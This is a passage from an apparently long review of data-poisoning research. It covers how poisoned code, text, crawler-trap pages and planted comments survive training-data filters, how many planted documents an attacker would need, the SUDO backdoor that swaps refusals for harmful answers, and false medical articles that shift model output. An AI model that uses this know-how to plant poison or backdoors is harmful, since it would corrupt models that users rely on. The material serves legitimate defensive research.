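The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, 95.0% of a sample of unfiltered GitHub files, and 95.3% of files from The Stack. The GitHub files came from 104 repositories in eight programming languages, and the team included obscure projects because popular ones might contain better code. With samples of this size, the gap of 1.4 percentage points between the poison and the unfiltered GitHub code could be due to chance.

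Filtering made almost no difference to the proportion of defective code either. Defects were present in 66.5% of the audited code documents before filtering and in 65.2% of the documents that passed. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. These checks don't detect an error such as two swapped branches in a program.

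Some stricter checks would not have helped much. The team found that 99.7% of the Poison Fountain code was syntactically valid. Only 3.0% of it tried to load software that the checker couldn't find, compared with 10.0% of the code in The Stack. Among Python programs that use the language's standard library, 3.4% of the poisoned ones and 3.8% of the real ones referred to something that isn't in the library. A filter that rejected every program with such a reference would discard more good code than poisoned code.

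For code, the evidence supports the first two claims about filters and poison. The pipeline did not separate poisoned code from real code, and it let nearly all of both through. Since 93.6% of the poison passed without revision, tailoring it to the filter could raise that rate by at most 6.4 percentage points. However, StarCoder2's training data came from code repositories, not web crawls, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to a public repository. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this had happened and did not measure it.

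### Text fares very differently from one pipeline to the next

The results for text are harder to interpret because the survival rates vary greatly and their meaning depends on the comparison. The team compared the poison with unfiltered pages from Common Crawl and with 2,000 pieces of real technical documentation of similar length from seven open-source projects.

| Source of the text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
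|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered crawl, all pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered crawl, pages that pass the language filter | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The poison survived the FineWeb and C4 pipelines more often than the average crawled page did, mostly because only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English and these pipelines discard the rest. Compared with pages that pass the language filter, the poison survived about as often in C4 and much less often in FineWeb.

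FineWeb removed nearly all of the Poison Fountain text, but it also removed nearly all of the real documentation, so the removals aren't evidence that it detected anything wrong with the poison. One heuristic rule caused 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. The rule comes from the filters for Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, and it requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter. Documentation often fails this test because it is full of numbers, operators and brackets. C4 doesn't have this rule, and it kept about half of both the real documentation and the poison.

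FineWeb kept 13.0% of the Poison Fountain text overall, but only 1.6% of the text written as documentation. Documentation made up 82% of the 50 documents that the team sorted. If that share holds for the whole output, documentation contributes about 1.3 of the 13 points, and the other 18% of the text, mostly news, contributes the remaining 11.7. This implies that FineWeb kept about 65% of the other text. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the true rate could be as low as 40%. Even so, the poison that doesn't look like documentation seems to have passed FineWeb at least as often as ordinary English pages did. The study has no sample of real news to compare it with.

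FineWeb did not reduce the share of defective text. It kept 27 of the 158 text documents that the team had read, and 23 of these (85.2%) were defective, compared with 69.6% before filtering. With only 27 documents, the increase could be due to chance.

### Why the DCLM classifier and the DCLM pipeline seem to disagree

When the team ran DCLM's quality classifier directly on the text, 42.6% of the Poison Fountain documents scored above the threshold for keeping them, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the unfiltered crawl. But the complete DCLM pipeline kept only one of the 968 Poison Fountain documents (0.1%).

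The two figures are compatible because the classifier runs last, on only the documents that passed every earlier stage of the pipeline. Li and colleagues compared four existing corpora before they built DCLM-Baseline, and adopted the heuristic filters of RefinedWeb, which produced the best models. In the rebuilt pipeline these filters include the Gopher rules, so most of the documents that the classifier would have scored highly are removed before it runs.

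This can't be the whole explanation, because FineWeb applies the same Gopher rules and still kept 13.0% of the poison. If the same 13.0% had reached DCLM's classifier and 42.6% of those documents had scored above the threshold, about 5.5% of the poison would have survived, or 53 documents instead of one. The documents that pass the heuristic rules must therefore score much worse than the ones that fail. The classifier's strong preference for documentation over news, shown in *Organize the Web*, would explain that pattern. The heuristic rules would remove most of the poison that looks like documentation, and the classifier would then reject most of the poison that looks like news. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their figures.

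The 42.6% is also weaker evidence about truth than it appears, because the English pages it is compared with are of every kind, including shops and personal blogs. The relevant comparison is with real documentation, whose scores the paper doesn't give. *Organize the Web* reports a figure of 42% for documentation, close to the poison's 42.6%, though that experiment used a slightly looser threshold. If the two figures are comparable despite that difference, the classifier scored the fake documentation much like real documentation.

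The low survival rate of the whole pipeline doesn't show that DCLM can detect poison, either. The pipeline kept 0.2% of the real documentation and 0.2% of the unfiltered crawl, or about four documents from each sample, and the difference between one survivor and four is too small to support a conclusion. The rebuilt pipeline keeps Poison Fountain text out of a corpus by discarding almost everything. It kept only 1.2% even of documents from FineWeb, which had already passed similar rules.

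### A score of 1.21 out of 5

Zhang and colleagues also scored the text with a FineWeb-Edu classifier. Poison Fountain text scored 1.21, compared with 1.14 for documents from FineWeb. They present this as a case in which a classifier rates generated text above genuine text. Both scores are far below the threshold of about 2.5 that a page needs to enter FineWeb-Edu.

The difference of 0.07 is also tiny. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found an average of 1.19 for their own random sample of FineWeb pages, so two samples of the same corpus differ by almost as much. The classifier therefore rated the poison about as educational as an ordinary web page. We can't tell from these averages what share of the poison would get into FineWeb-Edu, because some documents can pass even when the average is low.

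### Poison with a known effect

Poison Fountain's effect on models is unknown, so the team repeated the comparison with three poisoned datasets from earlier research, each of which had changed the behaviour of a trained model. Each poisoned document came with the clean original it was made from, which allows a closer match than comparing different documents.

One set has 445 film reviews with a rare word added as a trigger, and targets a program that labels reviews as positive or negative. Another, called TrojanPuzzle, has 180 pairs of code samples and targets tools that complete a programmer's code. The third has 2,000 pairs from an attack on the data that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer. Its trigger is the word "SUDO", and its poisoned examples replace refusals with answers to harmful requests.

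| Poison set | Difference under separate filters run in sequence | Range of differences across pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −3.4 points | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

A minus sign means that the poison survived less often than the clean originals. No difference exceeded 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poison survived more often. The reviews lost 3.4 points to a perplexity filter because a rare word in an odd place raises perplexity, but none of the three text pipelines includes such a filter. The SUDO answers sometimes survived more often than the originals because the Gopher rules remove very short documents, and a fluent answer is longer than a curt refusal.

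The 6.4-point limit applies to whole pipelines and to the filters run one after another. A single filter can show a larger gap. The Gopher rules alone accepted poisoned TrojanPuzzle samples 8.3 to 10 points more often than clean ones, again because the added material made short documents longer.

This is the study's best evidence that the pipelines do not separate poison from clean text of the same kind. It is weaker evidence of how these attacks would fare in practice, because developers don't normally run labelled reviews or preference data through a pipeline built for web pages. Except for the SUDO answers, the attacks also change only a small part of each document, which leaves little for a filter that scores whole documents to detect.

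### Nonsense in the right format

Fluency is not necessary everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also tested crawler traps, programs that lead a crawler through an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth. Two widely discussed ones are Nepenthes and Iocaine. Nepenthes writes its text with a Markov generator, which picks each word from those that followed the previous few words in a source text. Short stretches look plausible, but the whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages contain only titles, links and strings of words.

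These traps are meant to waste crawlers' resources, not to change models, and between 0% and 6.7% of their pages survived the three text pipelines. Iocaine is a more extreme example of the DCLM puzzle. When the team ran DCLM's classifier directly, it scored 89.7% of Iocaine's pages above the threshold, but in the full pipeline earlier filters removed every page before it reached the classifier.

A third trap, built by a blogger, did much better. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of its pages in Common Crawl's archive, and C4's kept 63.6%. To find out why, the team copied the format of the pages, filled them with Markov text based on nineteenth-century scientific prose, and then altered one surface feature at a time. All the versions were equally meaningless, but their survival rates ranged from 0% to 91.9% in FineWeb and from 7.4% to 49.2% in C4. A feature that decided survival in one pipeline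 could have no effect in the other. About half of the pages failed C4 because the prose they were based on discussed sexual selection, which triggered C4's list of blocked words.

A perplexity filter would catch most text like that on the Nepenthes pages. Only about 1% of those pages passed one after the team removed their web code. The same filter would not help against Poison Fountain, whose text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb documents. Its perplexity was also lower than FineWeb's when the team repeated the measurement with two larger models.

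### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

These survival rates matter only if a crawler stores the text. The team searched Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 for eight web addresses that Reddit users had said were serving generated pages. They downloaded every archived page from those addresses to check what it contained.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
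| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| The blogger's trap | 179 | 55 |
| The other five addresses | 0 | 0 |

Two sites run by Iocaine's developer and not mentioned in the Reddit posts accounted for another 4,353 distinct documents. The tools' developers ran all the sites where the team found generated text. One of the five addresses with no captures was an independent site that had installed Poison Fountain, so the study offers no evidence that websites run by Poison Fountain's volunteers have put anything into Common Crawl.

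Ten of the 14 Poison Fountain documents were code, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 pipeline. Removing duplicates had no effect on the 14, because the service generates a new document each time. This also makes the poison hard to trace. Every defect that the human readers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 collected responses, so searching the web for a known error finds only its source. The passages that do recur, such as licence notices, also appear in many legitimate files. Other collections could contain more of this text than anyone has found, particularly those of AI companies, which don't publish what their crawlers store.

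FineWeb can't contain any Poison Fountain text yet, because its newest crawl dates from June 2025, before the service existed. It does contain at least one page from Nepenthes, which the team found by searching two of FineWeb's 2025 crawls, with more than 443 million documents between them. The page is about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and its timestamp matches the capture in Common Crawl to the second. The language filter gave it a 98.5% probability of being English. Finding one page is consistent with the rebuilt pipeline, which predicts that 3.0% of the 34 Nepenthes pages captured in that crawl, or about one page, would get through.

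Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this output, so their study doesn't show whether Poison Fountain damages models. Fourteen documents in six months is far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Even that comparison makes Poison Fountain look stronger than it is, because a backdoor attack repeats the same trigger and behaviour in every document, while Poison Fountain makes a different mistake each time. A model's training data might state once that Fort Worth has a team called the Astros, and many thousands of times that the Astros play in Houston.

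## False claims in public comments, followed through a full filtering pipeline

Poison Fountain depends on website owners who volunteer to serve its output, and Zhang and colleagues found only 14 of its documents in six months of Common Crawl. Someone without volunteers or a website can still post comments on other people's pages. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to estimate the chance that a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. They then trained models on such comments to see what the models would learn.

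The team posted nothing on real websites because that could have harmed the sites and their users. They installed WordPress, the most common software for pages with comments, on their own machines. Its default settings allowed anonymous comments, and the team confirmed that a posted comment appeared in both the page's code and the plain text an extraction program produced from it. For the later steps, they used archived pages and a copy of a published filtering pipeline.

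### The chance that a comment survives

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(inclusion) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page).

For the first factor, the team examined a sample of Common Crawl's December 2025 archive. They found comment systems on 372,883 pages, 84,429 of which let visitors post without an account. WordPress ran 85% of the pages with comments.

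The filters come from the pipeline behind Dolma 3, the corpus the Allen Institute for AI used to train its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the stages, which resemble DCLM's. The pipeline first applies heuristic and language filters, then removes duplicate pages and long passages that recur across pages, and finally applies a fastText quality classifier.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from one million pages |
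|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters keep the page | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Duplicate removal keeps the page | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The quality filter keeps the page | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, and all five to about 0.13%.

An early stage of the pipeline can exclude planted text before any filter runs. The team also considered advertisements, which let anyone with a budget put text on thousands of pages, and found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. None contained a text advertisement, and 93% were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the page scripts that fetch advertisements. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames that the extraction program couldn't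 read. Text planted in this kind of advertisement therefore has a probability of inclusion close to zero, however well written it is.

### How many comments would yield 250 documents

At a rate of 0.134%, an attacker would have to try about 187,000 pages (250 / 0.00134) to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. This is a small part of the web. Common Crawl's June 2026 archive alone holds 2.10 billion pages, about 11,000 times as many.

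The figure of 187,000 also overstates the attacker's work, because it counts pages drawn at random, and 96.6% of those don't accept comments, so an attacker would skip them. If we count only pages that accept comments, the rate is 0.719 × 0.055, or 3.9%, and the attacker needs about 6,300 comments.

In another way, both figures understate the work, because they are calculated as if every comment stayed up until a crawler visited the page. Many sites delete spam or block automated posting. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for comment forms in the pages' code, which doesn't show these defences. If only one comment in ten stayed up long enough, the attacker would need 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. That share is hypothetical, and no live experiment has measured the real one. The crawler must also return to the page, which it may not do for months.

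Even if the survival estimates are right, 250 surviving pages may not be enough. That target comes from experiments on backdoors, and a page with one false comment near the bottom affects a model much less than a document written to poison it.

### Planted comments compared with natural ones

The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with natural comments. If both had passed at 7.2%, the attacker would have needed about a quarter fewer comments. The relative gap is larger than the one Zhang and colleagues found between Poison Fountain's code and real code.

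Much of the gap may come from differences between the pages rather than from the filters detecting something wrong with the planted comments, since a single comment usually makes up a small part of a page. Pages that have attracted comments are probably longer and more widely read than pages that merely accept them, and either difference could affect filtering.

The low absolute survival rate isn't evidence of detection either. *Olmo 3* started from 252.6 billion page captures, and 9.67 billion pages remained after heuristic filtering and duplicate removal. If the quality filter then drops the bottom 40%, about 2.3% of the original captures are left. Pages with planted comments therefore survived more than twice as often as the average capture. The comparison is loose because the 104 crawls used by *Olmo 3* often contained the same page several times, and duplicate removal deleted the extra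 copies. But the pipeline removes nearly all captures, and a planted comment doesn't seem to make a page much more likely to be removed.

### Repeated revision and the weight of the host page

Graf and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get more comments through by tailoring them to the filters. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments for three kinds of goal: spreading misinformation, such as the claim that raw pork is safe to eat; making damaging false claims about public figures; and confusing a model about its own identity or its maker. They put each comment on a simulated page, ran the page through the pipeline and gave GPT-4.1 the results to use in the next round. More rounds did not significantly raise the survival rate.

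A comment probably has little influence on whether its page passes, because the classifier scores the whole page. This explains the result more simply than the idea that the filters resist tailoring. In one of the team's examples, a comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia and that this explains the "crazy stunts" people do there. The page passed with a score of about 0.003, above the threshold of about 0.00001 for its topic, education and jobs.

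The arithmetic of fastText shows how little the comment could have contributed. FastText averages the contributions of all the words in a document to get the logarithm of the odds that the document is of high quality. If a comment makes up a share *f* of a page's words, then

*L*(page) = (1 − *f*) · *L*(host) + *f* · *L*(comment),

where *L* is the log-odds of each text. The pages in *Olmo 3*'s web collection average about 840 tokens. The gravity comment has 37 words, so on a page of average length *f* would be about 5%. Suppose that GPT-4.1 improved such a comment so much that its own score rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Its odds would rise 81-fold, but the odds for the page would rise by a factor of only 81^0.05, or about 1.25. The gravity page cleared its threshold by a factor of almost 300. Improving the comment would change the verdict only for a page that was already very near the threshold.

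A comment has more influence on a short page, and an attacker could write a longer comment. But the heuristic filters also apply to whole pages, and they mostly measure properties that a few sentences can't change much. The revision experiment is therefore good evidence that tailoring adds little when the poison is a fragment of someone else's page, but the result may not hold for poison that fills a page of its own. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote entire pages, which raised the average score.

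The quality filter keeps 47.1% of the pages that reach it. An attacker who could get every page past it would still need about 3,000 comments, down from about 6,300, because the pages would also have to pass the heuristic filters and duplicate removal. This roughly twofold gain is far smaller than the uncertainty about moderation.

Because the host page influences the result, the 5.5% average over many pages is also a limited guide to what attackers could achieve. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker might choose where to post. Choosing pages deliberately could raise the rate above the average, but the study did not measure by how much.

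### A lenient threshold in one pipeline

This pipeline's quality threshold is unusually easy to pass. *Olmo 3* sorts pages into 24 topics, ranks the pages within each topic by quality score and discards the bottom 40%. Because the cutoff depends on a page's rank rather than a fixed score, a page with a score of 0.003 could pass comfortably. By comparison, the DCLM classifier keeps about 10% of the pages that reach it, and FineWeb-Edu's keeps about 8% of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that even a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, with a threshold of 2 instead of 3, retains 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or 36%.

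If the last stage kept 10% of pages with planted comments instead of 47.1%, and nothing else changed, the attacker would need about 30,000 comments instead of 6,300. A stricter filter would raise the number needed, but by discarding most pages, with or without a planted comment.

The type of classifier matters as well as the threshold. *Olmo 3* trained its classifier on the same positive examples as DCLM's, which were instructions with answers and popular explanations from Reddit, plus two collections of chatbot conversations. A planted comment written as a question and answer resembles that material, so it might raise a page's score slightly. In *Organize the Web*, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept far less text from comment sections than DCLM's did.

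The choice of extraction program could also change the estimate. The 71.9% applies to Resiliparse, the program that *Olmo 3* used to extract text. FineWeb uses Trafilatura, which may keep more or fewer comments. A comment dropped during extraction can't reach the corpus, so this choice could matter more than the classifier. Graf and colleagues name the use of a single pipeline as a limitation and add that the crawlers of large AI companies may behave differently from Common Crawl's.

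Pages that pass the threshold can also appear in the training data more or less than once. *Olmo 3*'s developers repeated the best pages up to seven times and sampled more thinly from pages just above the threshold. They drew 4.51 trillion tokens from a web collection of 8.14 trillion, or 55%. If 60% of the collection passed the threshold, the average surviving token was used about 0.9 times. HalfLife's count is therefore about right on average, but a false comment on a highly ranked page could appear several times, while one on a mediocre page might not appear at all. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that follows *Olmo 3*'s repetition scheme with twenty quality levels but uses its own classifier.

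### What the models learned from the comments

To find out whether surviving comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data containing planted claims. They chose belief manipulation partly because fluent claims had survived rewriting better than artificial strings. Each claim favoured one of two similar companies: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. In a typical text, the question is which car is better on rough roads, and the answer is Citroën, because its cars handle uneven ground with more stability and comfort. The team wrote 20 such texts by hand for each pair.

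They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company and compared this rate with that of a model of the same size trained without poison. The clean models were close to neutral, preferring the favoured company 51% to 57% of the time.

The team tested each model twice, once after pretraining, when it is called the base model, and again after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage of training on chosen examples, used here to make the model follow instructions. The table shows the increase over the clean model in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

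| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

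The base models absorbed the claims. At the highest poisoning rate, the shift was about 20 points at every model size, which suggests a ceiling. For the largest model, a tenth as much poison had nearly the same effect, and a hundredth as much had more than half the effect. At the lowest rate, the effect grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2. Larger models may be better at learning from rare text. They may also have seen more poisoned comments, if the team trained them on more tokens at the same poisoning rate.

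Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, particularly in the larger models. At a rate of 0.1%, 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest, where it fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

### How far the fading can be trusted

The fading looks most like a trend at the highest rate. At the lowest rate, the fine-tuned models shifted by 1.5 to 4.2 points, with no clear direction as size increased, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up slightly more affected than the 65-million-parameter one. Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the effect in the bigger models, but the effect was also larger in those models before fine-tuning.

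The remaining shifts in the largest model also don't increase steadily with the dose. They were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points as the amount of poison rose a hundredfold. Perhaps fine-tuning leaves a small effect that doesn't depend on the amount. Or the differences may be partly noise, since they compare separately trained models and average only three pairs of companies. It is plausible that the real effect is about two points, or that there is none.

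In the main results, the poisoned text labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, like a chatbot transcript. That format would be easy to filter out, so the team repeated the test at the 0.1% rate with texts that labelled only the question and the answer, and with texts that had no labels and read like ordinary prose.

| Format | 1.3 billion, base | 1.3 billion, fine-tuned | 65 million, fine-tuned |
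|---|---|---|---|
| User and assistant labels | 19.0 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Question and answer labels | 19.3 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| No labels | 18.2 | −0.3 | 9.0 |

The three formats worked about equally well in the base model. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled text no longer affected the largest model. The unlabelled format most resembles a real comment and is presumably the hardest for a moderator to spot.

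Part of that drop could come from a change in the test. The team tested each base model in the same format as the poison it had been trained on, but tested every fine-tuned model in a chat format. For models trained on the claims as plain, unlabelled text, the second test was therefore less like the poison. This can't be the full explanation, because the smallest model was tested with the same change and still kept more of the effect from unlabelled text than from either of the other formats.

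Extending the trend to commercial models is also risky, because they are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters and go through much more extensive training after pretraining. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to gibberish and to answers in the wrong language depended on both model size and how far training had progressed. Those are different kinds of poison, but the result is a reason not to assume that a trend over five small models continues. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* provides a possible counterexample, comparing a 13-billion-parameter model given extra pretraining on state media with an instruction-tuned baseline.

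### What the fading does to the threat

Most people use fine-tuned models. If the results hold at larger scales, someone who plants comments to make a chatbot recommend Citroën would gain little, even if the comments pass every filter. Fine-tuning would then protect users from this kind of poison better than the quality filter, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

The protection is incomplete. Developers release base models for others to fine-tune as they choose. The experiments used one fine-tuning recipe, and a lighter one might leave more of the effect in place. The result also doesn't extend to backdoors. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors from pretraining persisted through fine-tuning and safety training. One plausible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to change the model's response to it.

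The amount of poison needed is a larger obstacle to belief manipulation than the survival rate suggests. *Olmo 3*'s training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, so the lowest poisoning rate tested in the experiments, 0.001%, would require 59 million poisoned tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is 1.2 million surviving comments. With 3.9% of comments surviving, the attacker would have to post about 30 million. In a crawl the size of June 2026's, some 71 million pages would accept comments, so the attacker would need to reach more than four in ten of them. A set of 250 surviving comments would make up about one part in 500 million of the training mix, nearly 5,000 times less than the lowest rate tested.

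The estimate of 6,300 comments and the 19-point shift describe different attacks. The estimate takes its target from backdoors, where the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the corpus. The shift comes from claims about well-known companies, at fixed shares. If the effect of a planted claim depends on how much other text about Citroën and Renault is in the training data, the share probably matters, and changing the model's preference through comments alone looks impractical. A claim about a subject that hardly anyone writes about might need far fewer comments. The experiments did not include such a subject or vary the number of poisoned comments separately from their share.

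## Fabricated medical articles and other documents that teach a model falsehoods

A poisoned document that passes every filter does harm only if training on it changes the model. In the comment experiments, planted claims about car makers and drug companies shifted the base models, but fine-tuning removed most of the shift. Medical falsehoods matter more because a patient may act on them. The best-known study of them used whole articles instead of short comments.

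### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training corpus of web pages, books, research papers and other text. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentions these 60 topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents, according to TechSpot's *Medical misinformation AI training data poses significant risks*. Many of the mentions are of common subjects such as depression and stroke, while particular drugs are among the topics mentioned least. Most of the mentions come from PubMed, the US index of biomedical research, which the team classed as stable because peer review controls what enters it. They classed Common Crawl, which supplies a smaller but significant share, as vulnerable.

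GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the false articles in the style of research reports. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. The model wrote 5,000 articles per topic and 50,000 per field, so the team must have attacked ten topics in each field and kept the other ten as controls.

According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the team trained one clean model and six poisoned ones from scratch. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 31.4 billion tokens of text. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of all the training tokens, not just the medical ones. These are heavy doses, since 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens come to 30 million tokens, and a model trained at the 0.5% rate must have seen each article about five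 times.

To measure harm, the team gave each model the start of a sentence, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. People then judged whether hundreds of the resulting passages were harmful. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics, and TechSpot reports that they also did so about medical topics the team had not attacked.

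### How much a dose of 0.001% did

The study became famous for a result from a separate set of vaccine experiments, which used much lower doses. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The million tokens amounted to 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. The model had 4 billion parameters.

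The 4.8% must mean percentage points, because the reviewers read only hundreds of passages, and detecting a relative rise of that size, say from 20% of passages to 21%, would take thousands. So the poisoning turned about one passage in twenty from harmless to harmful. That is a worrying result for a five-dollar attack, but it falls far short of Tangermann's headline claim that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised".

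The statistical evidence for this smallest dose is weak. Babatunde Carew, who summarised the study for clinicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and names the single training dataset as a significant limitation. The study also seems to have trained only one model for each setting. If so, it can't separate the effect of the poison from ordinary differences between training runs. The larger doses pushed the models in the same direction, which makes a real effect more plausible.

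Alber and colleagues put the false articles directly into the training batches, without filtering them first. Their experiment therefore shows what such articles do once they are in a corpus, but not how many would get past the filters. They suspect that the safeguards in AI systems rely too heavily on detecting alarming words, which medical misinformation doesn't need. C4's list of blocked words has the same weakness. It is harder to predict how quality classifiers would score such articles. FineWeb-Edu's criteria, for example, favor school-level material, so a fake clinical trial might score lower than a fake health leaflet.

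The team estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Scaling that estimate to a training mix as large as Olmo 3's gives about 120,000 articles and $300. These figures don't account for articles lost in collection and filtering.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. MedQA and MedMCQA consist of medical exam questions, PubMedQA consists of questions about the findings of research papers, and the other two are the clinical knowledge and professional medicine sections of MMLU. Together they contain about 6,500 multiple-choice questions. The team took the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer.

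Such a test can miss poisoning for several reasons. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* points out that MedQA and PubMedQA test knowledge retrieval and reasoning, and don't specifically measure misinformation. Few of the questions can have been about the poisoned topics, so a model that got all of those wrong would still lose little of its total score. And a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 31 billion tokens probably does little better than guessing on many medical exam questions, so its score has little room to fall.

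*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on the use of these models in clinics, concludes that benchmark performance can't serve as the main safety signal. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose filters, so they can miss safety problems there too.

Three simple remedies also failed to reduce the harm significantly. The team told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. The first two results are weak evidence against these remedies, because the team tried them on the model with the 0.001% dose. That model's excess of harmful text was barely detectable, so the team would probably have missed a remedy that removed half of it. The models had also not learned to follow instructions, and according to the supplement,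 results may differ for models that have.

### The knowledge-graph check

Alber and colleagues then built a check for false medical statements in a model's output. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". The check runs on the trained model's answers, so it does not keep false articles out of a training corpus. NYU Langone says it works in near-real time.

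1. GPT-4 reads a passage that the model has written and extracts its medical claims as triplets.
2. A small embedding model trained on PubMed searches, MedCPT, compares each part of a triplet with the entries in the graph and finds the closest ones, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". Where an exact match exists, the check discards the looser ones.
3. The program looks up whether the graph contains the matched triplet. If it doesn't, the program treats the claim as false.
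4. A language tool looks for negation, because the graph stores almost only positive statements. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" matches a triplet that says aspirin may treat it. The graph lacks that triplet, and the negation turns the verdict from false to true.
5. The verdicts on the separate claims determine whether the check flags the passage.

The graph, called BIOS, holds 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, which its makers extracted automatically from PubMed papers and abstracts. The team also tried UMLS, a medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it contained too few of the relationships the check needs, with no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, for example.

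| Unit checked | Harmful items caught | Flagged items that were harmful | Correct verdicts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claim | 81.3% | 79.7% | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| Whole passage | 91.9% | 80.3% | 78.1% | 85.7% |

Press reports usually give only the 91.9%. The other figures allow one to work out how often the check raised a false alarm, if all of them describe the same set of passages. Let *h* be the share of passages that were harmful. The check missed 0.081*h*. For every harmful passage it caught it flagged 0.245 harmless ones (1/0.803 − 1), which makes 0.225*h* false alarms. Together these errors make up 21.9% of all verdicts, so

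0.081*h* + 0.225*h* = 0.219,

and *h* is about 0.715. False alarms were then 16% of all passages, while harmless passages were only 28.5%, so the check flagged more than half of the harmless text.

The check's false alarms hardly show in the test, where seven in ten passages were harmful, but they would in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would flag about 46 of them and about 540 harmless ones, so only 8% of its warnings would be right. If it behaved the same way as a filter for training documents, it would discard more than half of the sound medical text.

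Most of the errors seem to come from turning prose into triplets, not from the lookup. When the team skipped the extraction and gave the check true triplets from the graph mixed with scrambled ones, the check classified 99.4% of them correctly. That test was easier because the graph contained every true triplet in it. The check counts a true claim as false if the graph lacks it, for instance a claim about a new drug.

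### Fine-tuning on invented documents

Pretraining experiments are expensive, so many studies of implanted falsehoods further train a finished model instead. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called synthetic document fine-tuning and reported that it could insert all but the most implausible beliefs. They meant it as a tool for safety research, for example to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors. The method resembles belief manipulation by poisoning, except that the developer does it on purpose.

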